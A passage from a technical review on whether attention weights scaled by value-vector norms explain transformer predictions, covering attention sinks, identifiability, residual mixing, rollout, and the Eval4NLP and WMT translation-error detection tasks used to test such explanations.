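SEP's transformed vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights as Clark and colleagues, but when they multiplied the weights by the vectors' norms, the contributions of SEP, CLS, commas and periods were generally small. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between weight and norm, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors.

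| Attended token | Correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|
| SEP | −0.69 |
| CLS | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

(In an appendix, they describe the second quantity as the weight times the norm. That can't be right for ordinary tokens, because the product would rise almost in step with the weight.)

Short vectors also explain the small gradients. If we treat the attention weight as a free variable, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to it is

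$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = f(x_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

When $f(x_j)$ is very short, this dot product is small unless the loss is unusually sensitive to the head's output, so the gradients and the norms are not fully independent evidence. A large weight can have a small effect because the vector it multiplies may be short.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, reached the same explanation while trying to store BERT's activations in 8-bit numbers, which a few extremely large activations made difficult. More than 97% of these outliers occurred at SEP, periods and commas. The head linked to most of the outliers often put nearly all its attention on these same tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero. The softmax can never output an exact zero, so a head can get very close to doing nothing only if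 its input scores to the softmax are very far apart. Bondarenko and colleagues think the need for such widely separated scores produces the outliers.

They tested this with a "clipped" softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and sets any that fall below zero to zero. In the setting that worked best, every weight below about 0.03 became zero, so a head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would output nothing. BERT models trained this way had largest activations of about 20 instead of about 735, and they predicted masked words slightly better. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the outliers mostly disappeared once heads had another way to do nothing.

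The pattern also appears in models newer than BERT. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of tokens that attract far more attention than their content seems to justify, cites studies that found unusually short value vectors for such tokens in newer models, including Llama and OLMo. But a short vector can still matter. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in most layers of a Llama model, and the model's predictions got worse. They also found that weight × norm identified important tokens better than raw weights did, though also accounting for the vectors' direction worked better still.

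### Common words have shorter vectors

The separator token shows why norms matter for understanding a head, but it is a weaker reason to use them to find translation errors. Special tokens aren't words in the translation, so an explainer can leave them out of the ranking without calculating norms. The case for scaling then depends on how it affects the ranking of punctuation and ordinary words.

Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by how often they occur in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, with the most frequent word, "the", in first place. They compared this ranking with each token's attention weight and its value vector's norm, both averaged over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the norm, so rarer words tended to have longer value vectors. Its correlation with attention weight was only 0.06.

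Special tokens and punctuation account for only a small part of this. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation was still 0.69 for norms, and it rose to 0.28 for weights. BERT seems to discount common words mainly by giving them short vectors. This makes sense for a model trained to fill in missing words, since "of" and "the" give little information about which word is missing.

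This tendency to favour rare words could help an explainer or make its results misleading. Words such as "withdrawal" carry more of a sentence's meaning than "the", and a translator may well care more about errors in them. Scaling could therefore improve agreement with human marks simply by ranking rare words higher, whether or not those words affected the model's score. An explainer that ranked words by rarity alone would have some of the same advantage without using the model. Adding up the scores of word pieces already favours rare words, and scaling can increase that effect.

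### How much a head changes a token

Value-norm scaling compares tokens within one head, but it does not show how much that head's output matters once the layer has added it to the token's existing vector and, in BERT, normalized the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to these steps. They split each updated vector into a part that came from other tokens and a part that came from the token itself, and calculated

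$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{part from other tokens}\| + \|\text{part from token } i\|}$$

The table gives the average on Wikipedia text for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, an English model from the same family as XLM-RoBERTa. The weight-only versions use the corresponding shares of attention.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
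| Weights and norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the existing vector counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, norms and the existing vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these, plus normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judging by raw weights, each layer seems to replace almost everything at a position with information from elsewhere. In the most complete calculation, less than a fifth comes from other tokens. Attention rollout assumes the half-and-half split in the third row, so it overstates the mixing in these models by a factor of two to three. This is again partly because heads put large weights on short vectors.

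Attention-based explanations rely on the vector at each position still mainly representing the word there. This is more plausible if each layer changes the vector only moderately, although the changes accumulate over 24 layers. But moderate changes also make it more likely that a head with an interesting pattern has little influence on the final score.

In the follow-up, the vectors of common words in BERT-base took in more context than those of rare words, and so kept less of their own information. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large but disappeared or reversed in four smaller versions. These results concern the mixing ratio rather than the norms, but they show that frequency patterns in BERT-base may not hold for another model.

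### Testing norms on word alignment

Word alignment is the task of matching each word in a translation with the source word it translates. It is a useful test because people can mark the correct matches and, like quality estimation, it requires a model to compare two languages. In the 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English on proceedings of the European Parliament, using five different random seeds. They gave it existing translations and recorded which German word each English word attended to most, first by weight and then by the length of the weighted vector. The alignment error rate is 0 when these matches agree perfectly with the human alignments.

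At each step, the model reads one English word and predicts the next. Suppose it has just read "a" and is about to produce "student". In the earlier layers, attention tends to go to "ein", which matches "a". In the later layers, it tends to go to "Schüler", which matches "student". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored the alignments both ways, once for the word just read and once for the word about to be produced.

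| Matched English word | Layers | Error, weights | Error, norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word being produced | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word being produced | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word just read | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Norms reduced the error rate in all four comparisons. The lowest rate, 25.0, was between those of two standard statistical aligners, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). The advantage of norms was larger when the experiment was repeated with eight heads per layer instead of four. For the word just read, the best layer in that experiment had an error rate of 38.7 with weights and 26.3 with norms, and the results with weights varied much more between seeds.

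Norms help mainly because, as with the separator token, heads often put large weights on the token that marks the end of the German sentence, even though its vectors are short. Whenever that token had the highest weight, Kobayashi and colleagues counted the English word as having no match. They note that earlier studies had probably left this token out. Ignoring the end token might therefore give some of the same improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from better ranking among the German words.

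It also tests more than value-norm scaling. The norm-based method includes the output projection, and it scores a layer by adding up the weighted vectors from all the heads before measuring the length of the sum. Contributions from different heads can therefore cancel out, which scaling the weights within each head does not account for.

Reading the attention at the right step reduced error more than scaling by norms did. With raw weights, matching the attention to the word just read instead of the word being produced cut the best layer's error by 17.9 points. Scaling by norms cut it by 6.3 points for the word being produced and 4.8 for the word just read. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Chen, Liu and colleagues obtained an error rate of 20.9 on German-to-English translation with raw weights alone, compared with 33.3 for the usual method. This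 shows that raw weights can produce good alignments, but Chen, Liu and colleagues trained their models differently, so it doesn't prove that raw weights are better than norm-scaled ones.

The same result weakens an argument against attention. Bastings and Filippova had cited alignment as a task where saliency methods beat attention, but the gradient-based method they were referring to had an error rate of 36.4 in Chen and colleagues' comparison, much higher than attention's with the right step and layer.

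Chen and colleagues chose the layer without human alignments. They trained a second model to translate in the opposite direction and picked the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best. Averaging the weights over all layers instead raised the error from 20.9 to 54.7.

Norms are a less reliable guide to which layer or head to use. For the word just read, the layer whose contributions had the largest average norm was also the best one. For the word being produced, the layer chosen this way had an error rate of 83.0, much worse than the average layer. Choosing a single head by norm was unreliable even for the word just read, with error rates between 23.6 and 25.7 for four of the seeds and 77.5 for the fifth. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, cites evidence of a similar difficulty in that model, where most of the important heads remain hard to interpret even with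 norms.

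## What does the value norm leave out?

The value norm measures only the length of a token's vector, so it leaves out the vector's direction and everything the model does after the head adds the vectors. Some of these omissions can make the ranking of words within a single head wrong, and others affect how closely that ranking relates to the final prediction.

### Direction

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their transformed vectors have only two dimensions.

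| Token | Weight | Vector | Contribution | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | (5, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| Second | 0.4 | (−5, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2.0 |
| Third | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |

The first two contributions cancel, so the head outputs (0, 0.4). All of that comes from the third token, which weight × norm ranks last.

One remedy is to measure how far each contribution points in the same direction as the output:

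$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|}$$

These scores add up to the length of the output. Here they are 0, 0 and 0.4. A token whose contribution opposed the output would get a negative score.

The norm still measures how far the output would move if one vector became zero and nothing else changed. Without the first vector, the output would move from (0, 0.4) to (−2, 0.4), a distance of 2.0, which is exactly the first token's scaled norm. The projection instead measures a vector's share of the current output. The two produce the same ranking when the contributions are all perpendicular to one another, because each share is then the squared length of the contribution divided by $\|y_i\|$. Many more vectors can be nearly perpendicular to one another in 64 dimensions than in two, so complete cancellation is probably rare.

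A vector's direction also carries information. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found evidence that in BERT the angle of a token's vector encodes most of the information about which word it came from, although they studied the vectors that pass between layers rather than value vectors. More direct evidence comes from Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), whose results for Llama favoured a score that included direction over weight × norm.

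### Before or after the output projection

Treviso and colleagues measure $\|v_j\|$, the length before the output projection, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measure $\|v_j W^O\|$, the length after it.

Measuring the lengths of value vectors before the output projection, rather than after it, can change how tokens rank if the projection stretches some directions more than others. Suppose two tokens have equal weights and the value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the projection halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The lengths are 3 and 2 before the projection but 1.5 and 4 after it, so the ranking reverses. A reversal is possible only when the ratio of the larger scaled score to the smaller is less than the ratio of the projection's largest stretching factor to its smallest, which is 4 in this example. In randomly selected heads of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the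 largest factor was at least 1.8 times the smallest. They measured the value matrix and the output projection together, so the figure for the projection alone could be larger or smaller.

There is also a reason of principle to prefer the later measurement. For any invertible matrix $M$, we could replace a head's value matrix $W^V$ with $W^V M$ and its output projection $W^O$ with $M^{-1} W^O$. The two changes cancel:

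$$x_j W^V M \, M^{-1} W^O = x_j W^V W^O$$

The model would compute the same output for every input, but its value vectors would have different lengths, which might change the ranking of the words. The norm before the projection therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike the norm after it. Training won't produce just any $M$, so the rankings from the two norms may be close in practice. Comparing them on the same heads would show how close.

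The documentation for the released code doesn't quite settle which version produced the 2021 results. Treviso and colleagues' team, IST-Unbabel, describes the scores there as attention multiplied by "norm(values)", which fits the published formula. But the option that selects this method is called "weighted_norm", which would fit either version.

### When several sets of weights give the same output

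A head can also produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Scaling doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the scaled scores are 0.25, 1.0 and 0.75 in the first case, which ranks the second token highest, and 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 in the second case, which ranks the third token highest.

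Brunner and colleagues worked out when this can happen. Let $A$ be the head's matrix of weights, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ transformed vectors, so that the head's outputs are $AT$. If value vectors have $d_v$ dimensions, at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. With more tokens than dimensions, some rows are combinations of others, and there are nonzero matrices $\tilde{A}$ for which

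$$\tilde{A}T = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (A + \tilde{A})T = AT$$

The altered weights in each row must still add up to 1, which removes one more dimension and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the row. The weights must also stay non-negative, but the softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change is nearly always possible.

With 64 dimensions per head, this argument applies to sequences of 66 or more tokens. For an 80-token translation pair, there would be at least 15 independent ways to change each row of weights without changing the head's output.

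Effective attention subtracts the part of each row that $T$ maps to zero. When Brunner and colleagues applied it to BERT's attention on Wikipedia text, the middle-layer peak in attention to the separator token disappeared. This agrees with the finding that the separator has short vectors. But as Kobayashi and colleagues point out, the correction is all-or-nothing, so a token with a very short vector can keep its full weight. Effective weights can also be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) instead proposes "efficient" attention, which removes the ambiguity and keeps the weights as proportions.

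The ambiguity may be smaller than the number of dimensions suggests. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a head must produce its weights from queries and keys. If keys have $d_k$ dimensions, the score matrix that enters the softmax has rank at most $d_k$, so the head may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected to swapped weights in LSTMs on similar grounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that attention weights can be non-unique, and they suggest smaller keys or larger value vectors as a solution. In their tests on ten text classification datasets, making the weights more identifiable did not harm performance.

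For long translation pairs, any ranking of attention weights is limited in what it can explain, because different sets of weights can give the same head output. Later layers receive the same vector whichever set the head used, so the prediction can't depend on which one it was.

### After the head has finished

The residual connection adds a token's existing vector to the heads' outputs, and the sum is then normalized. After both steps, less than a fifth of an average updated vector in BERT-base comes from other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-large are more relevant to translation quality estimation, because that English model has the same 24 layers of 16 heads as XLM-RoBERTa Large. With weights and norms alone, other tokens seemed to supply 87.8% of the updated vector. Including the residual connection reduced this to 19.8%, and also including normalization reduced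 it to 19.7%.

The average covers a wide range, from 4.3% to 87.9%. The share from other tokens also tends to fall with depth, and in RoBERTa-base its rank correlation with layer number was −0.98. A head in an upper layer may therefore rank words sensibly but have little effect on the vectors it updates.

Normalization can also change which contributions look largest. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this splits exactly into one term for each contribution $c_j$:

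$$g(c_j) = \frac{c_j - m(c_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $m(c_j)$ is the mean of the contribution's coordinates, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole sum, $\gamma$ holds the learned factors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. All the contributions at one position are divided by the same $s(y)$, so this division can't change their order by length. Subtracting the mean can change the order, and so can multiplying by $\gamma$, because a long contribution may become shorter than others if it lies mostly in coordinates that $\gamma$ shrinks.

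This calculation omits the second half of the layer, which contains a feed-forward network and a second normalization. *GlobEnc* (2022) reports evidence that the two normalizations counteract each other, so an analysis that includes only the first may be misleading.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the whole layer with a method called Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes at each position. The norm measures the effect of the same deletion at the head's output, while Value Zeroing also includes the residual connection, both normalizations and the feed-forward network. The paper reports that Value Zeroing did better than other analysis methods in tests based on linguistic evidence, probing and faithfulness. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used both raw attention and Value Zeroing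 scores as weights during training, and both consistently improved their models. This shows that the scores contain useful information, but not that they faithfully describe the model that supplied them.

### Mixing over many layers

Weight × norm also treats the vector at a word's position as if it represented only that word. Brunner and colleagues found that this assumption becomes less accurate with depth in BERT. A token's own contribution to the vector at its position fell steadily from layer to layer, but it typically remained the largest single contribution.

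Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along every path back to the input and adds up the paths. Suppose the upper of two layers takes 0.8 of a vector from position 1 and 0.2 from position 2. If the first word supplied 0.7 of position 1 and 0.1 of position 2, its share of the upper vector is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

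They also proposed attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes, so a path carries only as much as its narrowest section. In this example the first word would get 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. As a reference, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the prediction. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with that effect over 2,000 sentences.

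| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By the last layer, rollout and flow did much better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer did nearly as well as rollout over all six layers, as we should expect if the main problem is that vectors in the upper layers no longer represent single words. The improvement also depended on the model and task. On a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, over 100 examples.

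These gains are over raw attention, not over norms, which neither method uses. Abnar and Zuidema also averaged the heads in each layer. Their methods can analyse heads separately, and anyone who chose a head because it finds errors would need to do that, because averaging would dilute whatever made the head useful.

Later methods replace the raw weights with better measurements before combining the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which measures interactions between tokens over all the heads, the residual connection and the normalization, and then aggregates them into scores for the input words. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI's explanations are more faithful and more robust than those from gradient-based methods. That is a stronger claim than an improvement over raw attention, but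 it doesn't show how much ALTI improves on norms.

*GlobEnc* adds the layer's second normalization and combines the layers by rollout. Its evidence bears more directly on norms, since it found that within a single layer this fuller analysis was more accurate than partial ones. However, it measured accuracy against an improved version of Hidden Token Attribution, Brunner and colleagues' gradient-based method, so the result shows better agreement with another explanation method that may have errors of its own.

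### The same scores for every output

A perfect account of how attention mixes vectors would still not show how the model uses them. Suppose a final layer uses only the first coordinate in the three-token example. The first token then raises the result by 2.0, the second lowers it by 2.0, and the third has no effect. If the layer uses only the second coordinate instead, only the third token affects the result. Weight × norm gives the tokens the same scores in both cases: 2.0, 2.0 and 0.4.

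Rollout has the same limitation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that rollout gives an image patch the same score whichever class the model favours. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for explaining models, compares attention scores for a BERT model that answers questions, and describes importance scores calculated for a particular output as more meaningful than attention weights or norms. This demonstration on one model is weak evidence, but it matches what we would expect from the argument.

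DecompX, a method from 2023, goes furthest in closing this gap. It keeps each input token's contribution separate through all the layers, including the feed-forward networks, and passes the contributions through the final classifier. Each token then gets a positive or negative score for a particular output. Multiplying attention by gradients also connects the scores to an output, with less computation.

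A quality estimation model has only one output, so there are no competing classes to confuse. The norm's lack of a sign still matters, because a word that lowered the quality score and a word that raised it by the same amount can have the same norm, even though the model treats only the first as an error.

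## How can finding translation errors test an explanation?

A translation can be bad because of one or two wrong words, which people who know both languages can mark. These marks provide a check on word-level explanations that doesn't depend on the model being explained. The model is trained only on scores for whole sentences. When it gives a translation a low score, an explainer ranks the words by how much they seem to have lowered it. Researchers can then compare this ranking with the words people marked.

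Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues organized a competition around this comparison and reported it in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021). Six teams ran their systems on the same new test set, giving each sentence pair a quality score and each word an importance score. Researchers had traditionally treated scoring sentences and marking wrong words as two tasks, each with its own training data. The organizers proposed treating the wrong words as the explanation of the sentence score. If this works, annotators don't need to label individual words for training.

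Translation errors are harder for an explainer to find than the clue words in a film review. "Dull" suggests a negative review in almost any context, but "Austria" is a translation error only if the source sentence means something else. Unless it relies on a shortcut such as favouring rare words, an explainer can find such an error only if the model has compared the translation with its source. Agreement with human marks measures an explanation's plausibility, and may or may not also be evidence of its faithfulness.

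### The 2021 test set

The Eval4NLP test set has 4,590 sentence pairs in four language pairs. The Estonian-English and Romanian-English translations came from an existing dataset, MLQE-PE. For Russian-German, the organizers ran Wikipedia sentences through a multilingual translation model. They used Google Translate for German-Chinese because the multilingual model's output was too poor.

Annotators first rated each translation with a slider on a hidden scale from 1 to 100, where 51 to 70 meant understandable with a few errors and above 90 meant perfect. Unless they considered the translation perfect, they then highlighted the words that justified their rating. Their instructions were to highlight all the necessary words and no others. They also highlighted the source words that had caused the errors.

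Three people annotated each Estonian-English and Romanian-English pair, and up to four annotated the others. A word counted as an error if most of the annotators had highlighted it. When the number of annotators was even, the organizers gave more weight to those who agreed better with the rest.

| Language pair | Sentences | With errors | Translation words marked | Source words marked | Kappa, translation | Kappa, source |
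|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian-English | 1,000 | 718 | 18% | 14% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Romanian-English | 1,000 | 665 | 13% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Russian-German | 1,180 | 1,061 | 21% | 21% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| German-Chinese | 1,410 | 911 | 12% | 11% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It is needed here because two annotators who each mark few words will agree on most words by chance. If each marked a random 13% of the words, they would agree on about 77% of all words.

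If each annotator marked the share of words in the table, a kappa of 0.67 means roughly that the second annotator also marked about 71% of the words the first had marked. For Estonian-English, the figure is only 55%. An explainer can therefore disagree with the official labels about as much as a competent human does. Still, agreement was higher than the 0.25 to 0.34 that Lommel and colleagues had reported for Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators also classify each error in detail.

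Fomicheva and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses in the labels. Annotators can't highlight a word that is missing from the translation, such as an article that the system left out, so they can mark an omission only in the source sentence. The majority vote also discards information about severity, because a word that two of three annotators highlighted counts the same as one that all three did.

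### Human marks and post-edits

MLQE-PE already had word labels for the Estonian and Romanian sentences, but they came from post-editing. A translator corrects the machine's output, then a program aligns the two versions and labels every unaligned word as an error. This is cheap, but the labels record the translator's changes, which may differ from the actual errors.

For example, one Romanian sentence says that on 20 August, Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians. The machine translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." The translator moved the date to the front, replaced "started" with "began" and changed the ending to "the retreating Austrians". The alignment program had no operation for moving words, and it labelled every token in the machine translation as an error, even the date, which the translator had only moved.

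The annotators were much more selective. All three highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and only one highlighted "20" and "August". After the vote, three of the 11 tokens counted as errors. A good explainer has to rank those three above the other eight, so these labels can be used to test it. Under the post-edit labels, every token is an error, so every ranking scores the same.

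This is an extreme case, but post-editing also produced more error labels across the test set. It labelled 22% of the words in the Romanian-English translations as errors, while the annotators labelled 13%. For Estonian-English, the figures were 26% and 18%. Judged against the post-edit labels, an explainer that found exactly the words responsible for a bad translation would seem to miss many errors.

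### What the systems could learn from

The competition had two tracks. In the constrained track, teams could train on sentence scores but not on word labels, so they had to find errors by explaining the sentence model or by building an interpretable one. In the unconstrained track, teams could use any word-level data. A system there might have learned to label errors directly, in which case good results would show little about whether an explanation method works.

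The boundary was less strict in practice. One team, NICT-Kyoto, entered the constrained track with a system trained on word labels. It generated these labels automatically by machine-translating existing texts, aligning the results with human translations, and treating mismatches as errors. Fomicheva and colleagues accepted the entry but flagged it in the results. For judging attention as an explanation, the system belongs with those that had word-level supervision.

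Teams could train on MLQE-PE sentence scores for Estonian-English and Romanian-English. Russian-German and German-Chinese had no sentence scores for training, so models had to transfer what they had learned from other languages. Poor error detection in these pairs could therefore come from a weak quality model as well as from a weak explainer.

The results include only the 3,355 translations with less than perfect scores. Annotators highlighted nothing in the perfect translations, so these had no error words against which to score a ranking. Excluding them makes the test easier in one respect, because an explainer always ranks some word first and is never penalized for doing so in a flawless translation.

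### Three ways to score a ranking

The organizers calculated three metrics for each sentence and averaged the results, since importance scores from different sentences may not be comparable. The metrics use only the ranking of words by score within each sentence, and higher scores must indicate errors. For a baseline that used LIME, the organizers reversed the sign of the word scores because LIME was explaining a model in which higher output meant better quality. Attention weights have no sign to reverse, so using them in this test assumes that the words with the most attention are the most likely to be errors.

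The invented attention weights for five tokens from the Romanian-English sentence can show how the metrics work. "Austria" and "withdrawal" are the errors here.

| Token | Error? | Raw attention | Rank | Weight × norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "troops" | no | 0.10 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 |
| "pursuing" | no | 0.18 | 3 | 0.63 | 2 |
| "Austria" | yes | 0.20 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| "withdrawal" | yes | 0.12 | 4 | 0.72 | 1 |
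| full stop | no | 0.40 | 1 | 0.16 | 5 |

**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error token scores higher than a randomly chosen correct token. Two errors and three correct tokens make six pairs. With raw attention, "Austria" scores higher than "pursuing" and "troops", while "withdrawal" scores higher than only "troops", so the AUC is 3/6, or 0.50. After scaling, "withdrawal" scores higher than all three correct tokens and "Austria" scores higher than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

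**Average precision** looks at the rank of each error word and asks what share of the words down to that rank are errors. If a sentence has $K$ errors and the $k$-th of them to appear in the ranking has rank $r_k$, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{k}{r_k}$$

Raw attention puts the errors at ranks 2 and 4, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. Scaling moves them to ranks 1 and 3, which gives (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

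**Recall at top-K** is the share of the $K$ errors that appear among the $K$ highest-scored words. Here $K$ is 2, and the top two words are the full stop and "Austria" with raw attention, and "withdrawal" and "pursuing" after scaling. Each pair contains one error, so recall is 0.50 both times. Scaling replaced one correctly found error with another, and this metric does not reflect anything else that changed.

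Raw attention scores 0.50 on all three metrics, but chance level differs between them. For AUC, chance is 0.50. Random orderings of these five tokens have an expected average precision of 0.59, so raw attention does worse than chance on that metric. Their expected recall at top-2 is 0.40, so raw attention does slightly better than chance on recall. Chance levels for average precision and recall are lower on real sentences, where errors are rarer. On the competition's translations, the random baseline had an average precision between 0.29 and 0.36 and a recall at top-K between 0.17 and 0.25.

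AUC can also look too good when most words are correct. Suppose a 30-word translation has two errors, and an explainer ranks them fourth and sixth. The AUC is 0.875 because the errors rank above most of the 28 correct words. But average precision is 0.29, and recall at top-2 is zero, so a translator who checked only the two highest-ranked words would find neither error. Average precision and recall at top-K are therefore better guides to whether the highlights would help someone repair the translation.

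### From explanations to error spans

In 2022 the task moved to WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, where systems still had to find errors without learning from word labels. *COMETKIWI* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes the leading entry, which was again based on attention, combined with gradients. Its recall at top-K was 0.486, so on average its top-ranked words included just under half of a sentence's errors. The same team had submitted the 2021 attention-based system.

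By 2025 the competition was no longer about explanations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe a task in which systems had to mark the start and end of each error and label it as major or minor. They could learn from earlier human marks, and nothing required the marked errors to explain a sentence score. Every participating team used a large language model:

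- GemSpanEval, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built at Google by fine-tuning the open-weight model Gemma 3, learned to write out error spans from human annotations.
- The AIP team prompted OpenAI's reasoning models to copy the translation with tags around each error, a method that Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) present in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*.
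- AutoLQA, from the translation company Phrase, used fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT models.

The main score was a character-level F1, with half credit for finding an error but getting its severity wrong. GemSpanEval scored highest among the main entries, at 13.5%, ahead of AIP at 11.6% and AutoLQA at 9.1%. It narrowly beat xCOMET, an older baseline that scored 12.6%. xCOMET is a neural model trained to predict both error spans and a quality score, and it had access to a human reference translation.

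On the 14 language pairs with two sets of annotations, a second human annotator scored an average of 47.5% against the first, but the median was about 34%. English-Maasai raised the average. Annotators often marked the whole text as one error there, which is easy to agree on, and the second annotator scored 93.4%. In English-Japanese the second annotator scored only 12.0%, little more than AIP's 10.1%. The gap between people and models is real in most languages, but scores are low partly because it is hard to agree on exactly where an error starts and ends.

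These percentages can't be compared with the 2021 or 2022 results, because the earlier systems only had to rank words in translations already known to contain errors. The 2025 systems also had to decide whether a translation contained any errors and where each one began and ended.

Even the order of the 2025 systems depends on the metric. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) ranked 13 systems, including four language models they prompted themselves, on the two language pairs with MQM annotations. They recommend giving partial credit for overlapping spans and counting every error equally, whatever its length. If a person marks "in withdrawal" and a model marks only "withdrawal", the model gets full precision and a recall of 10/13, because it found 10 of the 13 characters. If an exact match were required, the model would get no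 credit. Giving full credit for any overlap would reward models for marking very long spans.

The recommended metric ranked Qwen3 235B, a prompted open-weight model, first, a version of GemSpanEval second, and one of AutoLQA's secondary entries last. But when Perrella and colleagues scored each translation separately and averaged the results, the AutoLQA entry came first and Qwen3 fell to tenth. They suspected that such averages favour systems that mark few errors, because a system that marks nothing gets a perfect score on every error-free translation. In the MQM test sets they examined, between 19% and 77% of translations had no marked errors.

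For 2026, WMT (2026) adopted the recommended metric and adjusted it for severity. The planned baselines are xCOMET and four recent language models: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that uses three separate prompts to find different kinds of error and rate each error's severity.

The conference takes place at the end of October 2026. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organizers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that small models with public weights now do well in at least part of the competition. Marking errors precisely still seems difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports results consistent with the large gap between models and people in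 2025, and finds that models agreed with people less on minor errors than on major ones.

Large language models that list errors directly are therefore the leading kind of system, and someone who only wants errors highlighted has little reason to extract them from attention weights. The order of scoring and marking errors has also reversed since 2021, when systems predicted a sentence score and then explained it by pointing to errors. In 2026, WMT automatically calculates the sentence score from the errors a system marks, starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A translation with one of each scores 87.5, and the two errors fully account for the missing 12.5 points. This makes the score easy to explain, but it doesn't show how the language model decided that those words were errors.

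## Does scaled attention find errors better than raw attention?

Scaled attention found errors better than raw attention in every comparison that Treviso and colleagues report for the same head, although most of the gains were small. Using only cross-sentence attention, which involves no norms, helped nearly as much. It is unclear why scaling helps, because the published results don't include a test of the norms on their own.

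### The model and the nine explainers

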